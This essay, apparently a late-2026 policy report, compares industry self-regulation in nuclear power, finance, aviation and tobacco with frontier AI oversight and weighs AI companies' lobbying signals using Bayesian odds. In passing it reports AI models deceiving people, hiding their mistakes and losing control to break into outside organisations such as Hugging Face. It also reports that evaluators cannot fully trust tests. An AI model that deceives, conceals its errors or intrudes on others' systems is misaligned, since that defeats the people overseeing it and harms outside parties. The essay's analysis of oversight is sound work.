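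The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011) studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for offshore drilling. Every two years, about 20 inspectors spent two weeks at each site and graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A third of the inspectors were borrowed from other utilities for that one inspection. INPO's president then revealed all the grades to the utilities' chief executives in a private meeting, where the head of any company with a 4 had to explain it. A 5 led to a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

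A bad grade costs a utility money as well as embarrassing it, because the utilities' mutual insurer sees the grades and charges more to cover badly rated plants. A utility that left INPO would risk losing its insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government regulator, can also close a plant. INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in 1984, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, whose concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. An industry panel then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

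American nuclear plants now have far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and their safety systems are more reliable. It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved, because there are no American nuclear utilities outside it to compare its members with. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), the industry's own account, also credits the NRC, its new focus on risk and the utilities' safety culture.

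INPO has also missed serious danger. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaks had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against a release of radiation. GAO (2004), the audit office of the US Congress, called it the most serious safety issue at a commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC had done no better than INPO. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response*, the agency announced a top rating for Davis-Besse in April, on the same day it reported how far the corrosion had reduced safety.

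INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, although it must make sure that the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules. Secrecy encourages candour, as it does for pilots who report their mistakes to NASA, but it also leaves the public unable to judge the inspectors. Outsiders saw INPO's report on Davis-Besse only because someone leaked it, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002).

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, is named for the utilities' situation. An accident at one company could turn the public against all of them, so each had a reason to care how well the others ran their plants.

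### Finance: two kinds of paid examiner

Before the crash of 1929, investors paid American credit rating agencies to judge which borrowers were likely to repay. Since 1970, the seller of a bond has paid for its rating, according to the US Senate subcommittee report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). A bank that disliked one agency's standards could therefore go to another. Moody's and Standard & Poor's each rated more than 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007. Starting in July 2007, they downgraded the vast majority of their top AAA ratings on mortgage-related securities to junk.

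The Senate investigators blamed the rating agencies' pursuit of market share and pressure from investment banks, but also inaccurate models and too few staff. Payment by the seller was therefore only part of the problem. The law made the problem worse by requiring many investors to hold highly rated securities, which guaranteed demand for ratings. It also barred the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from examining the substance of the rating models, so no official could step in before the ratings failed.

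Reform of the rating agencies was slow. Four years after Congress passed a law to fix the industry, the Center for Public Integrity (2014) found that the SEC had not implemented many of the proposed changes and that the agencies had fought off others. The law required the SEC to examine every registered agency each year, but it did little to change who paid for ratings, according to Insurance Journal (2011).

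Auditors of company accounts have a similar conflict of interest, because their clients pay them. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it had been paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting and other services than for the audit. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most consulting to the companies they audit and creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board's inspectors re-examine a sample of each large firm's audits every year, and a small firm's at least every three years. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. Most of its money comes from a levy on those companies, so an unhappy audit firm can't cut off the board's funds.

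Some foreign governments refused to admit the inspectors, which gave researchers a comparison group. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) found that auditors open to inspection did better work, even in countries that had their own audit regulator, although the two groups had looked alike before inspections began. Shroff (2015), in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, found that inspections of foreign auditors also improved their clients' accounts. The inspectors' reports also seem to be informative, at least about smaller firms. Zhang and Gunny, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, found that clients were more likely to have to correct their accounts if their auditors' reports listed serious deficiencies.

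The benefits look modest. American multinationals with many operations in countries that kept inspectors out were about 0.9 percentage points more likely to later correct their accounts than those with few such operations. The average rate of correction was roughly 11%. The board had existed for six years when the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, a few months after its auditor approved its accounts.

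Inspectors may also become lenient. The four largest audit firms had far fewer deficient audits in 2025 than in 2024. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) estimates that an improvement this large had a 1 in 14,000 probability of occurring by chance. This makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the audits improved or the inspections became less strict.

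In the years before the financial crisis, raters and auditors were both paid by the companies they judged, but only the auditors faced public inspectors who could assess the quality of their work. This difference lends some support to the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, who could lose their licences over bad assessments. The Gujarat trial also suggests that checks on examiners matter, although it changed how they were paid as well.

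### Aviation: Boeing's staff as certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has always lacked the staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's engineers approve designs on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint those engineers, and they dealt directly with the agency. From 2009, Boeing ran its own certification unit and chose the people in it.

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and an international panel of regulators later concluded that the FAA had not been adequately aware of how it worked. A false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

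Congressional investigators found a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the certifying staff who responded said they had felt undue pressure. But lack of knowledge only partly explains the FAA's failure. After the first crash, the agency's own analysts estimated that the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA had the power to ground the plane, but let it fly while Boeing worked on a repair. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

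Defenders of delegation can reasonably point out that it was also in use during the safest decades in American airline history, and that without Boeing's engineers the FAA would have needed thousands more of its own. Congress kept the system in 2020 but required the FAA to approve the individual engineers and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work. For AI, the case is a warning about relying on the developer's own employees. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers, who have less protection than Boeing's certifiers now have.

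### Tobacco: research and codes as a shield

In late 1953, after researchers had linked cigarettes to lung cancer, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York to plan a response. In January 1954 they published a statement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to pay for research into smoking and health and to cooperate with public health officials. The committee they set up funded real science, but it also helped the industry claim for decades that whether smoking caused cancer was still an open question.

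In a 1998 study, Barnes and Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 articles by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Companies may have sought out scientists who already agreed with them, so the figures don't prove that money changed anyone's mind, but a reader who relied on those reviews would have been misled either way.

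In 1964, after the US Surgeon General had declared smoking a cause of lung cancer, the Federal Trade Commission planned to require warnings on both cigarette packets and advertisements. The companies quickly adopted a voluntary advertising code with an outside administrator who could impose fines. The next year Congress required a mild warning on packets, but barred the commission from requiring warnings in advertisements for four years and overrode state rules on the subject. This closely fits the theory of forestalling, because the industry accepted a small burden and got protection from a larger one. Federal officials did not gain general authority over tobacco products until 2009, 55 years after the newspaper statement.

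A federal judge found in 2006 that the cigarette makers had conspired to deceive the public about harms they knew of, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have published evidence that their own models deceive people. The 1965 cigarette labelling law is a closer parallel, because a mild federal rule that displaces stronger state ones can suit an industry better than no rule at all. The strength of the federal duties therefore matters a great deal when a developer supports pre-emption.

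### Five conditions

| Case | Outside inspection | Penalty for leaving or failing | Regulator able to step in | Published results | Firms harmed by one another's accidents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | No, apart from voluntary peer review | Expulsion, never used | Only under separate environmental law | Emissions yes, progress on the codes no | Yes | No faster cuts in pollution, perhaps fewer accidents |
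| Responsible Care from 2005 | Yes, of management systems | Loss of membership | Only under separate environmental law | Partly | Yes | No measurable gain from certification |
| INPO | Yes, by peers | Yes, through insurance and other executives | Yes | No | Yes, strongly | Large improvement with several causes |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | No | No | No | Ratings yes, flaws in the models no | Little | Mass failure |
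| Company audits since 2002 | Yes, by a public board | Yes | Yes | Partly | Little | Modest improvement |
| Boeing's certification unit | Mostly by Boeing's own staff | Weak | Yes, but slow to act | No | Little | Two crashes |
| Tobacco | No | Weak | Hardly, until 2009 | Selectively | Yes, through lawsuits | Decades of delay |
| Frontier AI, December 2026 | Partly, and mostly voluntary | Weak in the US, stronger in the EU | Partly | Partly | Partly | Too early to tell |

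INPO and the post-Enron audits, the two cases with the best results, are the only ones that combined outside inspection, a real penalty and a regulator able to step in. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), Andrew King similarly writes that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. King draws partly on the same history, so his agreement is not entirely independent.

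Neither of the other two conditions looks essential. INPO kept its grades secret. The auditors' fates were not closely tied, and the surviving firms picked up many of Andersen's clients. Shared danger can also work against the public. Tobacco companies feared the same lawsuits, which gave them a reason to protect one another by disputing the evidence. Chemical companies shared a reputation, and King and Lenox note that a trade association can defend a reputation by changing public opinion instead of cutting the plants' emissions.

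### The entries for AI

**Outside inspection** is partial. Testers with good access have found serious faults, Anthropic has let evaluators work inside the company, and companies that signed the EU Code must normally use outside evaluators for their most capable models. But no American law yet requires anyone to test a frontier model, and the Illinois audits won't start until 2028. Outside inspection of AI in the United States is closer to that of Responsible Care in the 1990s, when members could volunteer for peer review, than to INPO's.

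In the United States, a company that refuses outside testing faces mostly bad publicity. A developer that breaks its own framework risks only a small fine under state law, and no insurer has as much influence over AI companies as the nuclear insurer has over utilities. The EU's much larger fines are a serious threat, although the European Commission has not yet opened its planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

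Regulators can intervene, but they have no settled way of doing so. The Commission can restrict a model's sale in Europe. A US export control directive led Anthropic to take two models offline, but the government had no published standard for such a step. Boeing's case shows that even a well-established power may go unused. An American official who wanted to stop a model today would have to improvise, probably relying on the developer for much of the information.

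AI companies publish more about their own failings than nuclear utilities do, including safety frameworks, test results and incidents, but they choose most of what to include. If California's lawsuit is right, OpenAI lost control of its agents far more often than its published cases suggest. The entry for published results is therefore "partly".

The last condition is the hardest to judge. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials in California and Brussels examined Anthropic too, which suggests that one company's accident can bring scrutiny to another. But Anthropic's model had also broken into outside organisations, so officials may have examined the company for that reason. An accident could also benefit a rival, because business customers can switch to another company's model within days. In 1979, most nuclear utilities had regional monopolies and could not take one another's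 customers. A disaster on the scale of Three Mile Island might lead to better inspections by making AI companies feel as exposed to one another's accidents as the utilities did.

### Whether AI is too different

The main objection to all these comparisons is that the AI companies have the expertise and the technology changes within months. An outside inspector might not understand the model, and a standard might be out of date before anyone could apply it.

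Finding overseers with enough expertise was also a problem in earlier industries. The Deepwater Horizon commission thought that government was unlikely ever to match the oil industry's technical knowledge. INPO pays industry salaries and borrows staff from the companies it oversees. Borrowed staff make up about a third of its technical workforce, according to the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). Its yearly budget is about $110 million, which Anthropic takes in within 15 hours at its reported revenue rate. AI companies could therefore afford a similar body, but secrecy may be an obstacle, because an engineer on loan from OpenAI could learn things at Anthropic worth far more than $110 million. The body might have to recruit former employees and university researchers, or make borrowed staff wait before returning to their own companies.

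The pace of change is the stronger part of the objection. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, told the Deepwater Horizon commission that his industry, unlike the nuclear plants that INPO inspects, kept moving to new places and introducing new technology. AI changes even faster. OpenAI released three models between June and mid-September 2026, so a visit every two years, or even every year, would miss most of what a developer sells.

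More frequent checks would help. INPO began monitoring plants continuously in 2014, and its staff now review performance together twice a quarter, which is more often than the 120-day interval that Massachusetts senators proposed for AI evaluations. But AI evaluators would still need a standard to judge against. Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with what a well-run plant looks like, whereas AI evaluators can't always trust even current tests, as Apollo found with Claude Opus 4.6. INPO's inspection manual would be of little use to Apollo, but AI oversight could still include a regulator able to act on an evaluator's findings and a penalty large enough for a developer to notice, whichever tests the evaluator used.

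## Weigh the signals against each other

Some of a company's actions may suggest that it accepts outside oversight, while others suggest that it is trying to neutralise that oversight. In 2026, Anthropic backed strict evaluations in Massachusetts but also circulated a federal draft with weak ones. A sincere company wants an outside check to work even when the findings hurt it, while a strategic company wants credit for accepting the check but hopes nothing will come of it. To combine the evidence, the reader should ask how much more likely a sincere company was to take each action than a strategic one.

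Most companies probably fall somewhere between acceptance and neutralisation. The distinction is still useful, because every law leaves companies some discretion and their motives help predict how they will use it.

### What makes a signal informative

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) analyses employers who can't see how able an applicant is and look at education instead. Education distinguishes the able applicants only if getting it is less of a burden for them than for the others, for instance because they find studying easier.

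The same condition applies to companies. If R is what a company gains when people believe it is sincere, a signal separates the two types when

cost to a sincere company < R < cost to a strategic company

Suppose, using invented figures, that R is $50 million and the signal is letting a regulator choose the company's examiner, who may publish everything. A developer with good test results would pay $5 million in staff time, so it accepts. A developer that has hidden bad results would also lose $500 million in sales, so it refuses. This kind of reasoning has a weakness, because a developer that cared nothing for safety would also accept if it expected good results.

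A large political donation does not by itself show that a company accepts outside oversight. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The rival fund, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million that year. The gift is decent evidence that Anthropic wants some regulation, since a company that wanted none would be unlikely to fund those candidates. But it doesn't show whether Anthropic's support is sincere or strategic, because the gift would cost the company $20 million either way. The sum is also small for Anthropic, at less than three hours of revenue at its later rate.

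It also matters whether the company can reverse its commitment. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about how the United States could reassure rival states, distinguishes costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", which remove the option of reversing course. Anthropic's old promise to stop training if it could not make its models safe enough was potentially very costly, but the company could withdraw it, and did. A company that helps pass a law gives up more, because it can't repeal the law by itself.

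Political scientists who study single cases sort evidence in a similar way. *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (Van Evera, 1997) describes several tests, including the hoop test and the smoking-gun test. Failing a hoop test rules an explanation out, but passing proves little. Smoking-gun evidence strongly confirms an explanation, though little can be concluded from its absence. The difference is easiest to see with invented probabilities.

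| Test | Sincere company | Strategic company | If it happens, multiply the odds of sincerity by | If not, by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: private drafts are as strong as public proposals | 95% | 70% | 1.4 | 0.17 |
| Smoking gun: company gives a regulator a permanent right to pick its examiner | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.8 |

Few real tests are this decisive. If sincere companies often circulate weak drafts because they are rushed, a weak draft doesn't rule out sincerity. It is what Van Evera calls a "straw in the wind", evidence that shifts the odds only slightly.

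### Ranking the signals

| Strength | Signal | Why a strategic company might send it too |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Endorsing a popular law | The publicity is good and the law may change little |
| Weak | Publishing new principles | Nobody can enforce them |
| Weak | Joining a forum | Members can influence its standards |
| Moderate | Supporting a specific text | The text may displace a stricter one |
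| Moderate | Publishing bad results | The company chooses which results, and when |
| Strong | Accepting examiners it does not choose | It expects good results |
| Strong | Backing a power to stop its own model | It expects officials never to use the power |
| Strong | Supporting a rule that rivals oppose | The rule may hurt the rivals more |
| Strong | Asking for less room to opt out | It already does what the rule requires |

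When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it pointed out that the law would formalise practices it and many other frontier developers already followed. That is a sensible argument for the law, but it also means the endorsement committed Anthropic to little. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on environmental ratings, makes the same point about endorsing a voluntary framework or publishing a net-zero pledge. Both cost a company little however it performs, whereas refitting a factory is expensive.

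Forums are harder to rank because some acquire real power. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies would model this body on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But a government agency supervises FINRA, which can expel a firm from the business. If the AI companies gave their authority similar powers and made it hard to leave, joining would become a strong signal of acceptance instead of a weak one.

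A company's support for a rule that its rivals oppose is strong evidence of acceptance only if the rule also burdens that company. The Massachusetts evaluations would burden Anthropic, which would have to pay for them and let evaluators publish. They are also popular. GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) describes a July 2026 poll in which most voters wanted the state to set AI safety standards without waiting for others. OpenAI and Google opposed the evaluations even though supporting them could have brought the same good publicity, so popularity alone probably doesn't explain Anthropic's support.

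Ordinary conduct can be as informative as a deliberate gesture. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests looking at the signals organisations give off in their ordinary work, partly because everyone wants the benefit of making a commitment without having to keep it. How a company answers a subpoena is a good example, since its lawyers are probably thinking about the case, not its reputation for openness.

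### One case in numbers

A reader can combine several signals by starting with the odds that the company is sincere and multiplying them by a ratio for each signal:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a sincere company would do this ÷ chance that a strategic one would)

Suppose a company endorses a popular law, backs stricter evaluation than its rivals want, and circulates a draft bill with weak standards for examiners. These events resemble Anthropic's record in 2026, but the probabilities are invented.

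| Evidence | Sincere | Strategic | Ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 1 to 1 |
| Endorses a popular law | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Backs stricter evaluation than rivals want | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 5.6 to 1 |
| Circulates a draft with weak examiner standards | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 1.9 to 1 |

Odds of 1.9 to 1 are a probability of about 65%. Leaving out the endorsement lowers this only to 63%, so the result depends almost entirely on the other two estimates.

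| Changed estimate | Probability of sincerity |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| A strategic company would back stricter evaluation 30% of the time, to burden its rivals | 38% |
| A sincere company would circulate such a draft 40% of the time, through haste | 79% |
| Both | 56% |

A reader who starts out more suspicious, at odds of 1 to 3, also ends at 38% without changing any of the estimates, so the 65% shouldn't be taken as a measurement. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, warn that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously in this kind of research, but they still find the method useful for showing exactly where people disagree. Here, someone at 38% and someone at 79% could agree about every event but disagree about how often companies support strict rules just to hurt competitors. Earlier industries offer some evidence on that.

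Multiplying the odds works only if each item adds new information. Suppose the company also praises the strict evaluation bill in a speech and repeats its support in a letter. Multiplying the odds by 5 for each would raise them to 47 to 1, or 98%. But a company that has backed a bill would probably praise it again, whether it is sincere or strategic. If a sincere company would do so 95% of the time and a strategic one 90%, each repetition multiplies the odds by only 1.06, and the two together raise the probability from 65% to about 68%.

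Double counting can also be unfair to a company. The weak examiner standards, the difficulty of blocking a model and the broad pre-emption in Anthropic's draft all came from one document by one team. A reader who treated them as three independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of one third, would cut the probability of sincerity to 17%. Together they may deserve a lower ratio than any one of them alone, but one much higher than 1/27.

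### Anthropic

The best case for Anthropic starts with Massachusetts, where it supported frequent outside evaluation that OpenAI and Google opposed. It has also given a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, employee-like access to its systems, though no law required it. Its published proposals also address the faults critics usually find in company-backed oversight. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) warned of "evaluator shopping" and suggested that agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. Anthropic would have had little reason to suggest random assignment if it wanted only a harmless audit. It also suggested pooled funding and said evaluators should generally be free to publish their concerns.

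The best case against it is the draft bill, because the June proposal shows what the company itself thought necessary.

| Subject | June framework | Draft bill, published in October |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Standards for evaluators, and perhaps a licence | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| After a finding of serious danger | An agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or limits on the model | The court gives the finding no special weight |
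| Going through a court | One option, perhaps with temporary measures before the court decides | The only way to stop a model |
| Overriding state law | Only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Overrides state law with weaker rules than the framework |

The draft's use of a court is not a complete reversal, because the framework had offered that as one safeguard against abuse. The other changes are harder to defend. The power to block models that Anthropic wanted in June went beyond current law and the existing proposals in Congress, but the power in its draft was weaker than the one in the FRONTIER Act, which came out in July. Hashim thinks the timing was particularly bad, because incidents over the summer had made strong legislation easier to pass.

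Hashim also suggests a motive that doesn't fit either type well. He sees the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself after a capricious government had targeted it. A company might sincerely want examiners but fear what officials would do with their findings. That would explain the weak blocking power, but not why evaluators could certify themselves.

Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on advanced AI before disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. This should not change the odds yet, because Anthropic could have been holding out for a stronger bill or a weaker one.

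Anthropic has a good record of letting outsiders examine its models, but a much less convincing one of letting anyone act on what they find. The Massachusetts bill doesn't settle the second point, because the state could not use the evaluations to halt development. Anthropic itself chose METR and can end the arrangement. It has proposed letting others choose its examiners, but no such rule binds it yet. Its promised support for federal bills will be a better test, especially if a bill includes licensed evaluators and a fast emergency order.

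### OpenAI

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up more than most endorsements would require. It also asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, which would have closed a gap that had just benefited it. It has published cases in which its models tried to hide their mistakes. In September, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News reports that this was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment.

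The word "parts" matters because support for the audits would be moderate evidence of sincerity, while support for the Secretary of Commerce's power to suspend a model would be strong evidence. OpenAI also opposed the Massachusetts evaluations and, earlier in the year, backed a liability shield in Illinois. California's attorney general alleges that the company lost control of its agents far more often than its published cases suggest, and that it withheld details during the investigation. If a court confirms these allegations, they should outweigh several endorsements, because answering an investigator is a test of openness that the company did not design.

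OpenAI seems most comfortable with oversight it can plan for, such as a yearly audit of its own framework or a disclosure schedule it wrote. It resists more when outsiders decide how often to look or which records they need. A sincere company worried about cost and delay would behave the same way as a strategic one, so the pattern is only moderate evidence against OpenAI's sincerity.

As of December 2026, there is better evidence that Anthropic wants strong outside examiners than that OpenAI does, but OpenAI has the clearest example of acting on a bad result, when it cancelled a release. But OpenAI's own staff produced that result, so the cancellation is stronger evidence of internal caution than of support for outside oversight. Neither company has shown that it would support a government order to withdraw its best model if it disagreed with the order.

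### Google and Meta

Google opposes the Massachusetts evaluations, according to PYMNTS, but has signed the whole EU Code, which normally requires outside evaluation of the most capable models. It also reportedly lobbied for the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. These positions are consistent with accepting one set of rules for a large market while objecting to additional state rules. They don't show whether Google would accept a strong federal evaluation law, and its opposition to one bill isn't evidence that it wants to weaken every other bill.

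Meta refused to sign the EU Code and reportedly lobbied for the moratorium too. This is evidence of resistance, at least to those measures, but not of pretending to accept oversight while making it ineffective. When a company openly refuses a check, regulators know they will have to rely on the law. Meta's arguments about legal uncertainty still deserve an answer, and its refusal is weak evidence of how it would treat an examiner it could not avoid.

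### Errors to avoid

A common error is to judge a company's intent instead of whether a check works. Evaluators who certify themselves are no more reliable if the clause allowing it was accidental than if it was deliberate. The Massachusetts evaluations could find dangerous models even if Anthropic supported the evaluations only to burden Google. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers Anthropic's draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would replace. Readers can check that judgement against the text without knowing Anthropic's motives.

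A company's actions also don't always reflect a single intention. Amodei says that he had not read the draft and that his team went beyond its task, while OpenAI's president funds a political group that may oppose the laws his company endorses. But any company can make the excuse that its staff exceeded their instructions. It is reasonable to hold a company responsible for any text its representatives give to legislators, but to ask for more evidence before calling the text part of a plan.

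People who have spent weeks finding weakened clauses can start to see capture in every amendment. OpenAI opposes the Massachusetts bill, but if it asked to postpone the evaluations until the state had defined a qualified evaluator, with a fixed final date, that would be a sound correction. Without that date, the evaluations might never begin.
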